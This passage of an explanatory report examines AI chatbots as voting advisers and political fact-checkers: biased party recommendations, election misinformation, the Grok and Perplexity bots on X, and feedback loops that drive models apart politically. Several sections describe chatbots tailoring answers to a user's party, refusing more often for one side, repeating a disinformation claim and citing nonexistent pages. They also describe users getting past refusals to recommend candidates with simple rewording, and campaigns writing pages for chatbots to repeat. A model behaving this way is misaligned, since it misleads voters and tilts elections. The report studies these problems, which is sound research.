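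The pattern also persisted without web search. In March, the researchers repeated the test with search on and off. Turning search off substantially weakened the effect of left-leaning opinions in Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok. They also tested newer and larger models. A left-leaning opinion made GPT-5.4 60 percentage points more likely to name the Communists without search and 56 points more likely with it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the increases were 42 points without search and 43 with it. These models must have learned the association in training. The same barriers may have kept newspapers out of the training text, but nobody has tested this. One test would be to let a model search only newspapers, then only party sites, and compare the advice it gave each time.

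Whatever the cause, the models' agreement gave voters little extra reason to trust them. A voter who compared several chatbots, as Rand suggested, might have found that all of them named the Communists and taken this as confirmation. But if five models had each broken a three-way tie at random, all five would have named the same party only about once in 81 attempts (3 × (1/3)⁵), so such frequent agreement suggests that the models share something that influences their choice.

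Suppose that a chatbot picks the better of two parties four times out of five. One recommendation then favours that party by odds of 4 to 1. Three independent recommendations for the same party raise the odds to 64 to 1, but if all three chatbots rely on the same page, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A voter therefore learns more by comparing the sources than by counting how many chatbots agree. Voters could hardly do this with Gemini, which included links in only 0.1% of its answers.

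### Two parties in the Netherlands

Eight days before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a test of four chatbots. It compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two websites that match voters with parties, according to its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Particle.news' *Dutch Regulator Warns Voters Off AI Chatbots After Tests Show Skew* identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and reports that the authority used simulated voters whose views matched the positions of Dutch parties. This gave the authority a clearer standard for judging answers than in Japan, where several parties could be an equally good answer.

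The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. If the simulated voters had been spread evenly over just ten parties, any two parties combined would have come first in 20% of cases. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the chatbots rarely put the liberal parties D66 and VVD first, and almost never the Christian Democrats of the CDA.

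Left-wing bias cannot explain this result, because the PVV came first more often (30%) than GroenLinks-PvdA (25%). *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the authority described the two parties as hoovering up right-wing and left-wing preferences. The Japanese models did something similar with the Liberal Democrats and the Communists. In both countries, the chatbots reduced a choice among many parties to little more than left or right, which puts smaller and more central parties at a disadvantage. Perhaps models associate each side with its best-known party, but neither test examined this.

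The authority urged voters not to use chatbots to choose a party, but it did not accuse the companies of deliberate manipulation. Most Dutch people had no plans to use chatbots this way. In a survey by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### Wrong facts in the American midterms

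Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, several organisations tested whether chatbots gave voters correct information. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. NPR reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline or a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may be inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

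Forum AI tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of their answers about the election, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The nonprofit found a clear error in only 5.1% of all the answers it checked. The tests used different questions, models and standards. Counting an answer as wrong if it contains any error also makes longer answers more likely to be marked wrong. If each claim has an independent 2.5% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.975²⁰).

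Some errors matter more to voters than others. Claude credited a congressman with another person's job as a school superintendent, a mistake that would rarely keep anyone from voting. But Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Checking an official website would have prevented this kind of mistake, but ChatGPT and Google's AI search directed voters to their state's election website in less than half of the nearly 1,000 answers that the States United Democracy Center (2026) collected.

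When the nonprofit asked about opponents' attacks on candidates, the chatbots also tended to cite less trustworthy sources, including more sites that an independent rating organisation had flagged. A false story can spread through such sources before anyone corrects it. In late October, three AI tools repeated an accusation of sexual misconduct against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The accusation showed signs of a Russian disinformation campaign. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Older and better-known falsehoods were less of a problem. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines even when users insisted on them, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained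 errors*.

Campaigns have an incentive to exploit this dependence on sources. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages so that chatbots will repeat them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. An open party website in Japan may have had the same effect by accident.

### When chatbots recommend candidates

Anecdotes show that a voter can easily get past a chatbot's refusal to recommend a candidate, but not how often this happens. A libertarian in Georgia told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that ChatGPT at first resisted naming the most libertarian candidate in a primary, but suggested one when he asked it to go by the candidates' voting history. NPR's journalists posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first, but after the journalists wrote that they were in a hurry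 and wanted a quick list, all except Gemini named candidates who matched the voter's stated politics.

Researchers at Yale studied such conversations on a larger scale in October. About 2,500 regular chatbot users in the 35 states with Senate races talked about the election however they liked with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 36% of the users asked for help choosing a candidate. The researchers recorded how often the chatbots gave a recommendation, but did not judge whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

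A team at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy instead used fixed questions, which 160 people in five states sent from their own ChatGPT accounts just before the election. A typical question named one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. About a week after the election, the team repeated the test with 167 people, asking whom they should have voted for. The preliminary results are in the CITP Blog post *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026).

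| Test | What the user had told the chatbot | How often it recommended a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| CITP Blog, before the vote | One priority | ChatGPT 0.3% (2 of 576 answers) |
| CITP Blog, after the vote | One priority | ChatGPT 5.5% (34 of 616 answers) |
| Asharq Al-Awsat on the Yale study | No political views | Grok 14%; the others did not do so regularly |
| Asharq Al-Awsat on the Yale study | Their political views | ChatGPT 79%, Claude 40%, Grok and Gemini in between |

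ChatGPT appears to have given recommendations far less often in the Princeton test than in the Yale test. The most likely reason is that the Yale participants could explain their views and ask again, whereas each Princeton question gave ChatGPT only one priority and allowed no follow-up. If so, audits that use single questions seriously underestimate how often people get recommendations. The two teams may also have counted different things as a recommendation, and neither tested the other's questions.

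Each participant in the Princeton study asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, which let the team measure how much the chatbot fitted its answers to the user. Before the vote, turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 of a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between answers). This shift was small compared with the reversals Törnberg and Schimmel produced by announcing the asker's party. After the vote the shift was 0.08, which could be due to chance. Memory had no apparent effect on outright recommendations, which mostly favoured Democrats and were equally common with it on and off.

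ChatGPT's sources also changed after the election. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company had added voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with election officials. Before the vote, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and a week later none did. The change in sources may have contributed to the rise in recommendations, or OpenAI may have relaxed a separate rule once the election was over. The questions had also changed from the future tense to the past, so a rule about upcoming votes might no longer have applied.

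Which chatbot a voter uses can matter more than how they word the question. In Convovo's test, the chatbots were reached through the companies' developer interfaces and had to name one candidate. Grok and GPT chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. OpenAI objected that its consumer app declines such requests. But according to IBTimes UK, Parikh told reporters that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards and produced largely similar choices.

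Parikh also found that GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and sometimes searched only for the Democrat, while Grok more often searched for immigration, taxes and crime. A model's choice of searches can therefore favour one side. Business agreements may also affect which sources a model reads, since GPT often cited the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, all of which have content partnerships with OpenAI. UA.News reports that GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of 30 races with search off, so sources do not fully explain its choices.

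A company could try to avoid these problems by making its chatbot refuse to recommend how to vote, but refusals can favour a side too. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused 21.1% of requests from voters with right-leaning opinions and 16.4% of requests from those with left-leaning ones.

### What voters can learn

Chatbots can also make voters better informed. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. Of those who had, 87% found the answers accurate, though users' impressions are weak evidence of accuracy.

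Researchers ran an experiment with 1,147 people to compare chatbots with search engines. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of these topics using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, assigned at random. On the topics they researched, both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, this improvement measured 0.26, and using a chatbot changed it by only 0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search engine users. Both groups moved slightly towards progressive views, by about the same amount, so the chatbots did not add a noticeable slant.

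In another experiment, with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade or to flatter the user made no difference to what people learned. This is surprising, given how well chatbots persuade in other experiments. Participants had a research task to complete, which may have kept their conversations focused on facts.

These results are compatible with the error rates in the American tests. The British participants researched subjects that journalists and scientists had covered for years, whereas a registration deadline in Michigan applies in only one state and may change before the next election. The chatbots in the British experiment could not search the web, but most chatbots now can. Web search removes one cause of outdated answers but makes the answers depend on the sources the chatbot finds.

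AI can also help people resist false stories about elections. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 registered voters AI-written material shortly before the 2024 presidential election, then showed them real articles with claims such as that dead people remained on the voter rolls. Some of the material refuted such rumours in advance, and the rest dealt with unrelated election topics. Voters who received the refutations believed the rumours less, both immediately and in a follow-up after the election. A static article worked about as well as a chatbot, although only a tenth of participants received an article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

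A chatbot built as a voter guide might combine these benefits with better control over sources. In a trial published in December 2025 and cited by Miyazaki and Hall, Velez, Green and Sevi concluded that voting-advice chatbots, in the words of their title, "inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters". The builder of such a guide could restrict it to official election information and each party's own answers to the same questionnaire, so no party would benefit from having the most accessible website. The builder would still choose the questions, as Kieskompas and StemWijzer do, and would have to make the guide list every party that fits equally well.

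## Rival AI fact-checkers on X

People usually question chatbots in private, but on X they can also do it publicly by replying to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" By early 2026, Grok typically answered below the post within about a minute. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a competing account that works the same way. Some posts get a verdict from both, which makes it possible to measure how often the two systems contradict each other on political claims.

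### Who asked which bot

"@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. They counted 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to ask for a fact-check of another post, and added requests that were worded differently. Fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

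X accounts do not state a party, so the researchers estimated each user's politics. Such estimates misclassify some people, which would usually make a difference between the parties look smaller than it is. Even so, the people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Users may not have picked a bot for its politics, though. Some Perplexity users may have already known its search engine, and the two bots' users may also differ in age or occupation.

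Democrats and Republicans both asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate, even though Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to left-leaning chatbots. Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers or ordinary people as judges found the same difference between the parties. But the bots judged only posts that somebody had questioned, so this result does not measure how accurate each party's posts are in general.

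### How often the verdicts agree

When both bots had rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, according to the February 2026 version of the paper. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. In the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply.

Two bots would sometimes agree by chance. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, studied a later sample of requests to Grok and found that it called about 40% of posts true and 38% false, and gave a mixed verdict on 20%. If two bots gave verdicts at random in these proportions, they would agree about 34% of the time (0.40² + 0.38² + 0.20²), and one would call a post true while the other called it false about 30% of the time (2 × 0.40 × 0.38). The real bots agreed much more often than this and contradicted each other much less often.

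When both bots gave a clear verdict, they agreed at most 79% of the time (52.6 ÷ (52.6 + 13.6)). The true figure may be lower because some of the agreements may have been between two mixed verdicts. Wack and Warren got a similar result when they gave about 600 of their posts to Perplexity's search model. Among the posts it could settle, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Someone who gets a clear verdict from each bot can therefore expect them to contradict each other roughly one time in five.

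The comparison with professional fact-checkers changed as the researchers revised their paper. The latest version, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds two authors. Wack and Warren report the figures from that version.

| Version | Requests | Posts that professionals rated | Grok agreed with a professional | Professionals agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
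| First version | almost 1.4 million | – | – | – |
| February 2026 | 1,671,841 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 1,555,275 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In February, Perplexity agreed with the professionals 57.7% of the time, and both public bots agreed with the professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with one another. In the latest figures, Grok's gap has shrunk to 1.4 points, which could easily be chance with only 188 posts. The newer figure is for Grok 3, so the change may partly reflect which version the researchers tested. In the February paper, versions of Grok that they reached through the developer interface had already done better than the public bot.

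The professionals' own agreement rate is surprisingly low, so they are only a rough standard for judging the bots. A bot can also agree with the professionals more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two professionals call a post false and a third calls it mixed. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a bot that answers "false" agrees with two of the three professionals. Grok's score therefore means that its verdict predicts a professional's verdict about as well as another professional's would. Grok may still make different mistakes, and a higher score may be possible.

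X has another check of its own, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on posts. X displays a note only if contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites a comparison of the bots' verdicts with these notes from the first version of the paper. The bots mostly agreed with the notes, but they rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts labeled misleading in notes.

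Some of these contradictions are probably only apparent. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true and found that 37.4% of the notes dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail without disputing the main claim. The comparison also tests the bots for only one kind of error, calling a false post true, because X never displays a note that confirms a post. A bot that answered "false" to everything would match every note.

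### Many questions, few readers

A typical public verdict reaches few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. About four in five requests were replies inside existing threads, where casual readers rarely look. Most users (76.8%) appeared in the sample only once. A few replies reached far larger audiences, so the median is a poor guide to total readership, but a typical verdict mainly influences the person who asked for it.

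The bots and Community Notes rarely covered the same posts. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of 69,157 posts, 4.9% received a note of any kind, displayed or not. When the user wanted to verify something, the share was 10%, but only 2.2% had a note that contributors rated helpful. Wack and Warren looked only at verification requests, from January and February 2026, and found displayed notes on 3.3% of 29,294 posts. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Most people who ask a bot will therefore see its verdict but no note, at least at first.

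Notes also leave much of the demand for fact-checks unmet. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, but X's rules kept all of them from public view. About a quarter of the questions were insincere, often meant to mock whoever wrote the post, but leaving those out barely changed the result. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, so the share of posts that were actually true could be different.

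Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the earlier trend forward and found that requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below it in the three months after Grok's launch. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to receive notes. Both findings can be right if volunteers lost interest in the whole programme rather than in particular posts. Something else that changed at the same time could explain the decline, so the evidence that Grok caused it is only suggestive. A shift from Community Notes to Grok would matter politically because people who usually disagree must approve a note, while one company can change Grok's verdicts by rewriting its instructions.

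### Whether people believe the verdict

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. For comparison, Glauser describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false information by nearly 28%.

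When the researchers named the bot, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. People probably react to what they know about Grok's owner. Musk's politics are famous, while few people could name anyone who runs Perplexity. This fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT persuaded people less once they read that it favoured the party they opposed. A general distrust of AI is an unlikely explanation. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still worked when readers knew that AI had been involved. Researchers could test whether Musk's ownership matters by giving people the same verdict from Grok with and without a reminder that he owns it.

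He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, tested political slant using two fact-checking bots without a famous brand, both built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They limited one bot's searches to left-leaning news sites and instructed it to convey left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. They instructed both to include a professional fact-checker among their sources where possible. Each answer began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

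In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated it again. The 412 people in the first experiment used both bots. The 293 in the second chose one, and 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives chose the bot from their own side. The table shows the average change in trust.

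| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People followed the bots even when they were wrong, and a wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much damage as a correct one did good. If a bot is right about true headlines with probability p and never answers "unverifiable", the first experiment's figures give

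average change in trust = 0.93p − 0.96(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above about 51%. The two bots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, well above that threshold, though the right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate. But the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which the bots were told to consult. On X, people often ask about claims that no professional has checked yet.

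The bot's politics mattered surprisingly little. The clearest exception concerned true headlines that were politically distant from the reader, which gained less trust when the reader also saw the bot as distant. In the researchers' statistical model of the first experiment, each further step between reader and bot on a seven-point scale changed the gain by

0.099 − 0.051 × (steps between reader and headline)

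For a headline four steps away, that is a loss of about 0.1 per step, which is small compared with an average gain of 0.93. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

These results seem to conflict with the party split over Grok, possibly because participants had to infer each bot's politics from a list of news outlets, coloured source labels and the slant of its answers, whereas many Americans already have an opinion of Musk. Participants also had to question the bot before re-rating a headline, so they could consider its reasons and sources as well as its name.

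### What to make of a disagreement

Suppose a post claims that unemployment in a state has doubled under its governor. Grok calls this true and Perplexity calls it false. Let a be the probability that Grok is right about such claims and b the probability that Perplexity is. If their errors are independent and the reader had no view beforehand, then

odds that Grok is right = a(1 − b) ÷ (b(1 − a))

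When two equally accurate bots disagree, each is equally likely to be right, however accurate they are. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 85%, which is close to the accuracy of the two slanted bots, the odds favour the better one by only 1.6 to 1. Readers can therefore learn little more from the verdicts alone than that the claim needs a closer look.

Agreement between the bots would be more informative, unless they shared a source of error, as the chatbots in Japan probably did. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, posts claimed that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts had both wrongly confirmed the claim, and that six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it as fact.

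The reader has to compare the bots' reasons to get further with the unemployment claim. If both cite the same official table but give different numbers, at least one is wrong, and the reader can check the table for the correct number. Asking each bot again also helps, because the disagreement may only reflect one bot's inconsistency. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave conflicting verdicts. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a claim that both bots called true until a reworded question changed Perplexity's answer.

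In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own verdicts. It concluded that the models were unreliable, especially on breaking news. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, Grok missed some manipulated material but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. The models may therefore agree when asked again a day later simply because someone has checked the claim in the meantime.

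The two bots may also have used different sources. A household survey might show that unemployment has doubled, while a count of people claiming benefits shows a much smaller rise. Each bot could report its source correctly, and the reader would have to decide which measure fits the claim. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants, not including Grok, on 100 claims and found that Perplexity retrieved the most credible sources.

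The sources can be hard to compare. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. Answers that cite sources can also be unreliable. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu* (2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Just Facts accepted only 46% of the sources that four chatbots cited, and 32% of Grok's. A quarter of the cited web pages did not exist. The Straits Times (2026) reports that in Forum AI's test of answers about the news, the answers with the strongest-looking citations were among the most likely to contain hidden errors.

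Suppose someone instead posts that the governor has wrecked the economy. Both bots might confirm that unemployment rose from 3% to 6% while wages also grew, yet one calls the post true because of the lost jobs and the other calls it false because most workers earn more. More statistics won't settle the disagreement, because it depends on how much weight jobs should have against wages. Readers can recognise such a case when both bots confirm the same figures. The labels "true" and "false" hide this value judgement, so each bot would do better to confirm the figures and leave the judgement to the reader.

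Some disagreements are only about how strictly to judge small errors. Grok gave 167 posts a mixed verdict, and Perplexity's model judged 100 of them accurate. Perplexity's model may have missed minor errors in those posts, or Grok may have been stricter about small exaggerations. Differences like these could also explain much of the disagreement among professional fact-checkers.

A single disagreement cannot show that either bot is politically slanted, but a pattern over many claims might. Just Facts asked each chatbot 100 questions that invited it to accept a false claim. Grok correctly answered 73% of the questions based on falsehoods associated with the right and 84% of those based on falsehoods associated with the left. ChatGPT's figures were 94% and 75%, so Grok did worse on the right's falsehoods and ChatGPT did worse on the left's. But Just Facts had to decide which claims were false,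 on subjects that included abortion and gun control. If any of those claims depended on values, Just Facts would have counted political disagreement about them as factual error.

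## Users who choose the AI that suits their politics

Renault and colleagues found that on X, Republicans tend to ask Grok questions and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity, but these users may have had reasons other than politics. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) tested the choice more directly in an experiment with 1,884 Americans. Participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose a system for a task in which they were paid for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and to see either political or general-knowledge material first.

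*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by several of the same researchers, builds on this experiment. It reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later, paid one. A 20-point gap would mean, for instance, that 60% of one party and 40% of the other chose the same system.

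Payment would not necessarily shrink the gap. Choosing a system for its politics could now cost participants money, but a Republican who believes that Grok is more accurate also has a financial reason to choose it. Payment did not necessarily widen the gap either, because participants had also seen more of the systems' answers by the later task.

In the later task, 71% of people also returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the four. The paper's calculations imply a rate of about 65% for people who saw neutral labels and 77% for those who saw brand names. Brand names therefore explain only a little of the loyalty, and people may have returned to the system they thought gave the best answers.

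Outside the laboratory, most Americans use the same few systems. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 8% of adults use Grok and 6% use Claude, far fewer than use ChatGPT. So at most 14% of adults use either of the two systems on which the parties clearly differed. The experiment also left out price, habit and what an employer provides, which presumably matter too.

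### How an audience could change its model

Developers can train a model further on audience feedback, meaning the ratings and choices of its own users. If most of those users are Republicans, the training may move the model towards Republican views, which could attract more Republicans. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral. The loop requires that people choose systems partly for their politics, that feedback from a one-sided audience changes a model's answers to questions it never rated, and that users notice the change and act on it.

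To test the effect of feedback, the researchers used OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with Democrats' and Republicans' answers. For each of 500 questions, a model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users then compared the answers. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer with the most support among real Democrats and rejected the one with the least, and simulated Republicans did the same based on real Republicans' support. One audience was 90% Democratic and the other 90% Republican. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each audience's preferences, so the copies differed only in who had rated the answers.

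The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties are far apart, and ran the whole procedure five times for each of three models. On average, the two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B disagreed on 40.9% of the questions, those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 20.6%, and those of Mistral-7B on 12.1%. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular among Democrats on average. For any one model, the probability of getting that result in all five runs by chance is 1 in 32.

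Some of the disagreement must be noise, because training involves random choices that would make even two copies with the same audience differ a little. The researchers did not train such pairs for these three models. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, however, two copies that learned from random samples of the same general public disagreed on only 3.8% of the questions. That suggests noise explains little of the larger differences.

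The amount of training greatly affected how often the copies disagreed. With gentler settings, Qwen's copies disagreed on 3.1% of new questions and Mistral's on 3.8%. In the smaller Qwen model, collecting more ratings also increased disagreement, from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9% with 50, though the users in the larger group were no more partisan.

A model might also learn a political pattern from feedback and apply it to other topics. To test this, the researchers removed every question about one area, such as foreign policy or immigration and culture, trained the copies on the rest, and then tested them only on the removed area. Qwen's copies still disagreed on 39.8% of the questions and kept from two-thirds to more than four-fifths of the original party difference, depending on the prompt format. The pattern was weaker in the other models. Mistral showed it reliably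 only on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's answers changed without consistently following party lines. Some of these tests were small, and the one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

The transfer probably happens because the training text links opinions that tend to go together, so a model that learns to favour one party's answers on taxes may also move towards that party's answers on immigration. If so, users who rate only answers about taxes could change what a system writes about immigration.

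### When small differences grow

To study what happens when choice and training repeat, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users belong to a camp centred on −0.4 and half to one centred on 0.4, and their views never change. The models start close to the centre, with small random differences between them. In each round, every user chooses a model and is more likely to pick one that is politically close:

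probability of choosing a model = e^(−α|x − z|) ÷ the sum of the same term for all four models

Here x is the user's position, z is the model's, and α, the choice sensitivity, is how strongly political distance affects the choice. If α is 0, politics makes no difference. If α is 4, a user at 0.4 choosing between models at −0.05 and 0.05 picks the nearer one about 60% of the time.

Each model then moves towards the average feedback f from the users who chose it, while a second force pulls it back towards the centre:

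new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

In the main simulation, the feedback rate η is 0.05 and the pull to neutral λ is 0.01. The update rule resembles the averaging formula for people who move towards a chatbot, except that the model moves towards the people.

Suppose that a model always has the same audience, 90% from the right-hand camp and 10% from the left-hand one. Its average position is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. A model that starts at 0 moves to 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016 in the first round. It stops moving when the two forces balance:

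0.05 × (0.32 − z) = 0.01 × z, so z = 0.016 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 0.27

After 11 rounds the model has covered about half that distance. It never quite reaches its audience's average, because the pull toward neutral holds it back.

In the full simulation, the audience changes as the model moves. The paper finds the point at which differences begin to grow by running many simulations, but its equations also yield an approximate condition. The following derivation uses those equations and is not in the paper. Suppose that one model is a small distance δ to the right of the average model. Users on the right then choose it about 1 + αδ times as often as they otherwise would, and users on the left 1 − αδ times as often. If users are on average a distance D from the centre, the model's audience has an average position of αDδ. Putting this into the update rule gives

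new δ = δ × (1 + η(αD − 1) − λ)

The difference grows if the term in brackets is greater than 1, that is, if

αD > 1 + λ/η

With the paper's values, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.01/0.05 = 1.2. The simulated users are on average about 0.41 from the centre, so α must exceed 1.2/0.41, or about 2.9.

It is unclear whether real users are that sensitive. The experiment measured the gap between the parties' choices, but that gap could come from users who react strongly to a small political difference or weakly to a large one. Törnberg and colleagues therefore calculated α under two assumptions about how much further one system seems from a user's politics than the other. The last column below adds the result of the derivation.

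| Gap between the parties' choices | Assumed extra distance to the less congenial system | α | Change in a small difference per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.2 | 1.03 | shrinks about 4% |
| 10.3 points | 0.1 | 2.07 | shrinks about 2% |
| 19.9 points | 0.2 | 2.02 | shrinks about 2% |
| 19.9 points | 0.1 | 4.03 | grows about 2% |

The spiral starts in only one of the four cases, the one closest to the α of 4 that the researchers use in their main simulation. They acknowledge that this value is near the top of the plausible range. People may also see Grok and Claude as much further apart than 0.2 because Musk's politics are so well known, and the same gap in choices would then imply a lower α. But the main simulation leaves out people's tendency to return to the same system, which strengthens the spiral.

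In the simulations where differences grow, the models mostly keep their original order. Their starting and final positions have a correlation of 0.974, so a model that begins slightly to the right usually ends up clearly on the right, although no company intended it. The researchers confirmed the cause by shuffling the feedback among the models before each update. Users still chose models by politics, but the models hardly moved apart.

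Models can move apart without driving their users apart. Suppose everyone on the left used one model and everyone on the right another. The two audiences would average −0.41 and 0.41, and by the update rule the models would settle at about −0.34 and 0.34, closer together than their users. By the averaging formula, people who moved a little towards their own side's model would end up slightly nearer to the other side, though also more like the rest of their own. The risk of driving users apart is greater if the most partisan users give most of the feedback, because a model could then settle further from the centre than its average user. The simulation cannot test this because its users' opinions are fixed.

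### What the spiral still lacks

All of the feedback in these training experiments was synthetic and stronger than real feedback would be. If 55% of Democrats chose one option in the survey and 45% the other, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. The 90/10 audiences were far more one-sided than anything the choice experiment found. Törnberg and colleagues present the work as a test of a mechanism, not an estimate of what is happening in the market.

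Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so nobody outside knows whether any of them trains a model mainly on its own users' political preferences. No one has shown that users notice the differences such training produces, either. The researchers suggest an experiment in which people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which. If people chose at random, a system's answers could change a lot before its audience did.

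### Pooling the feedback

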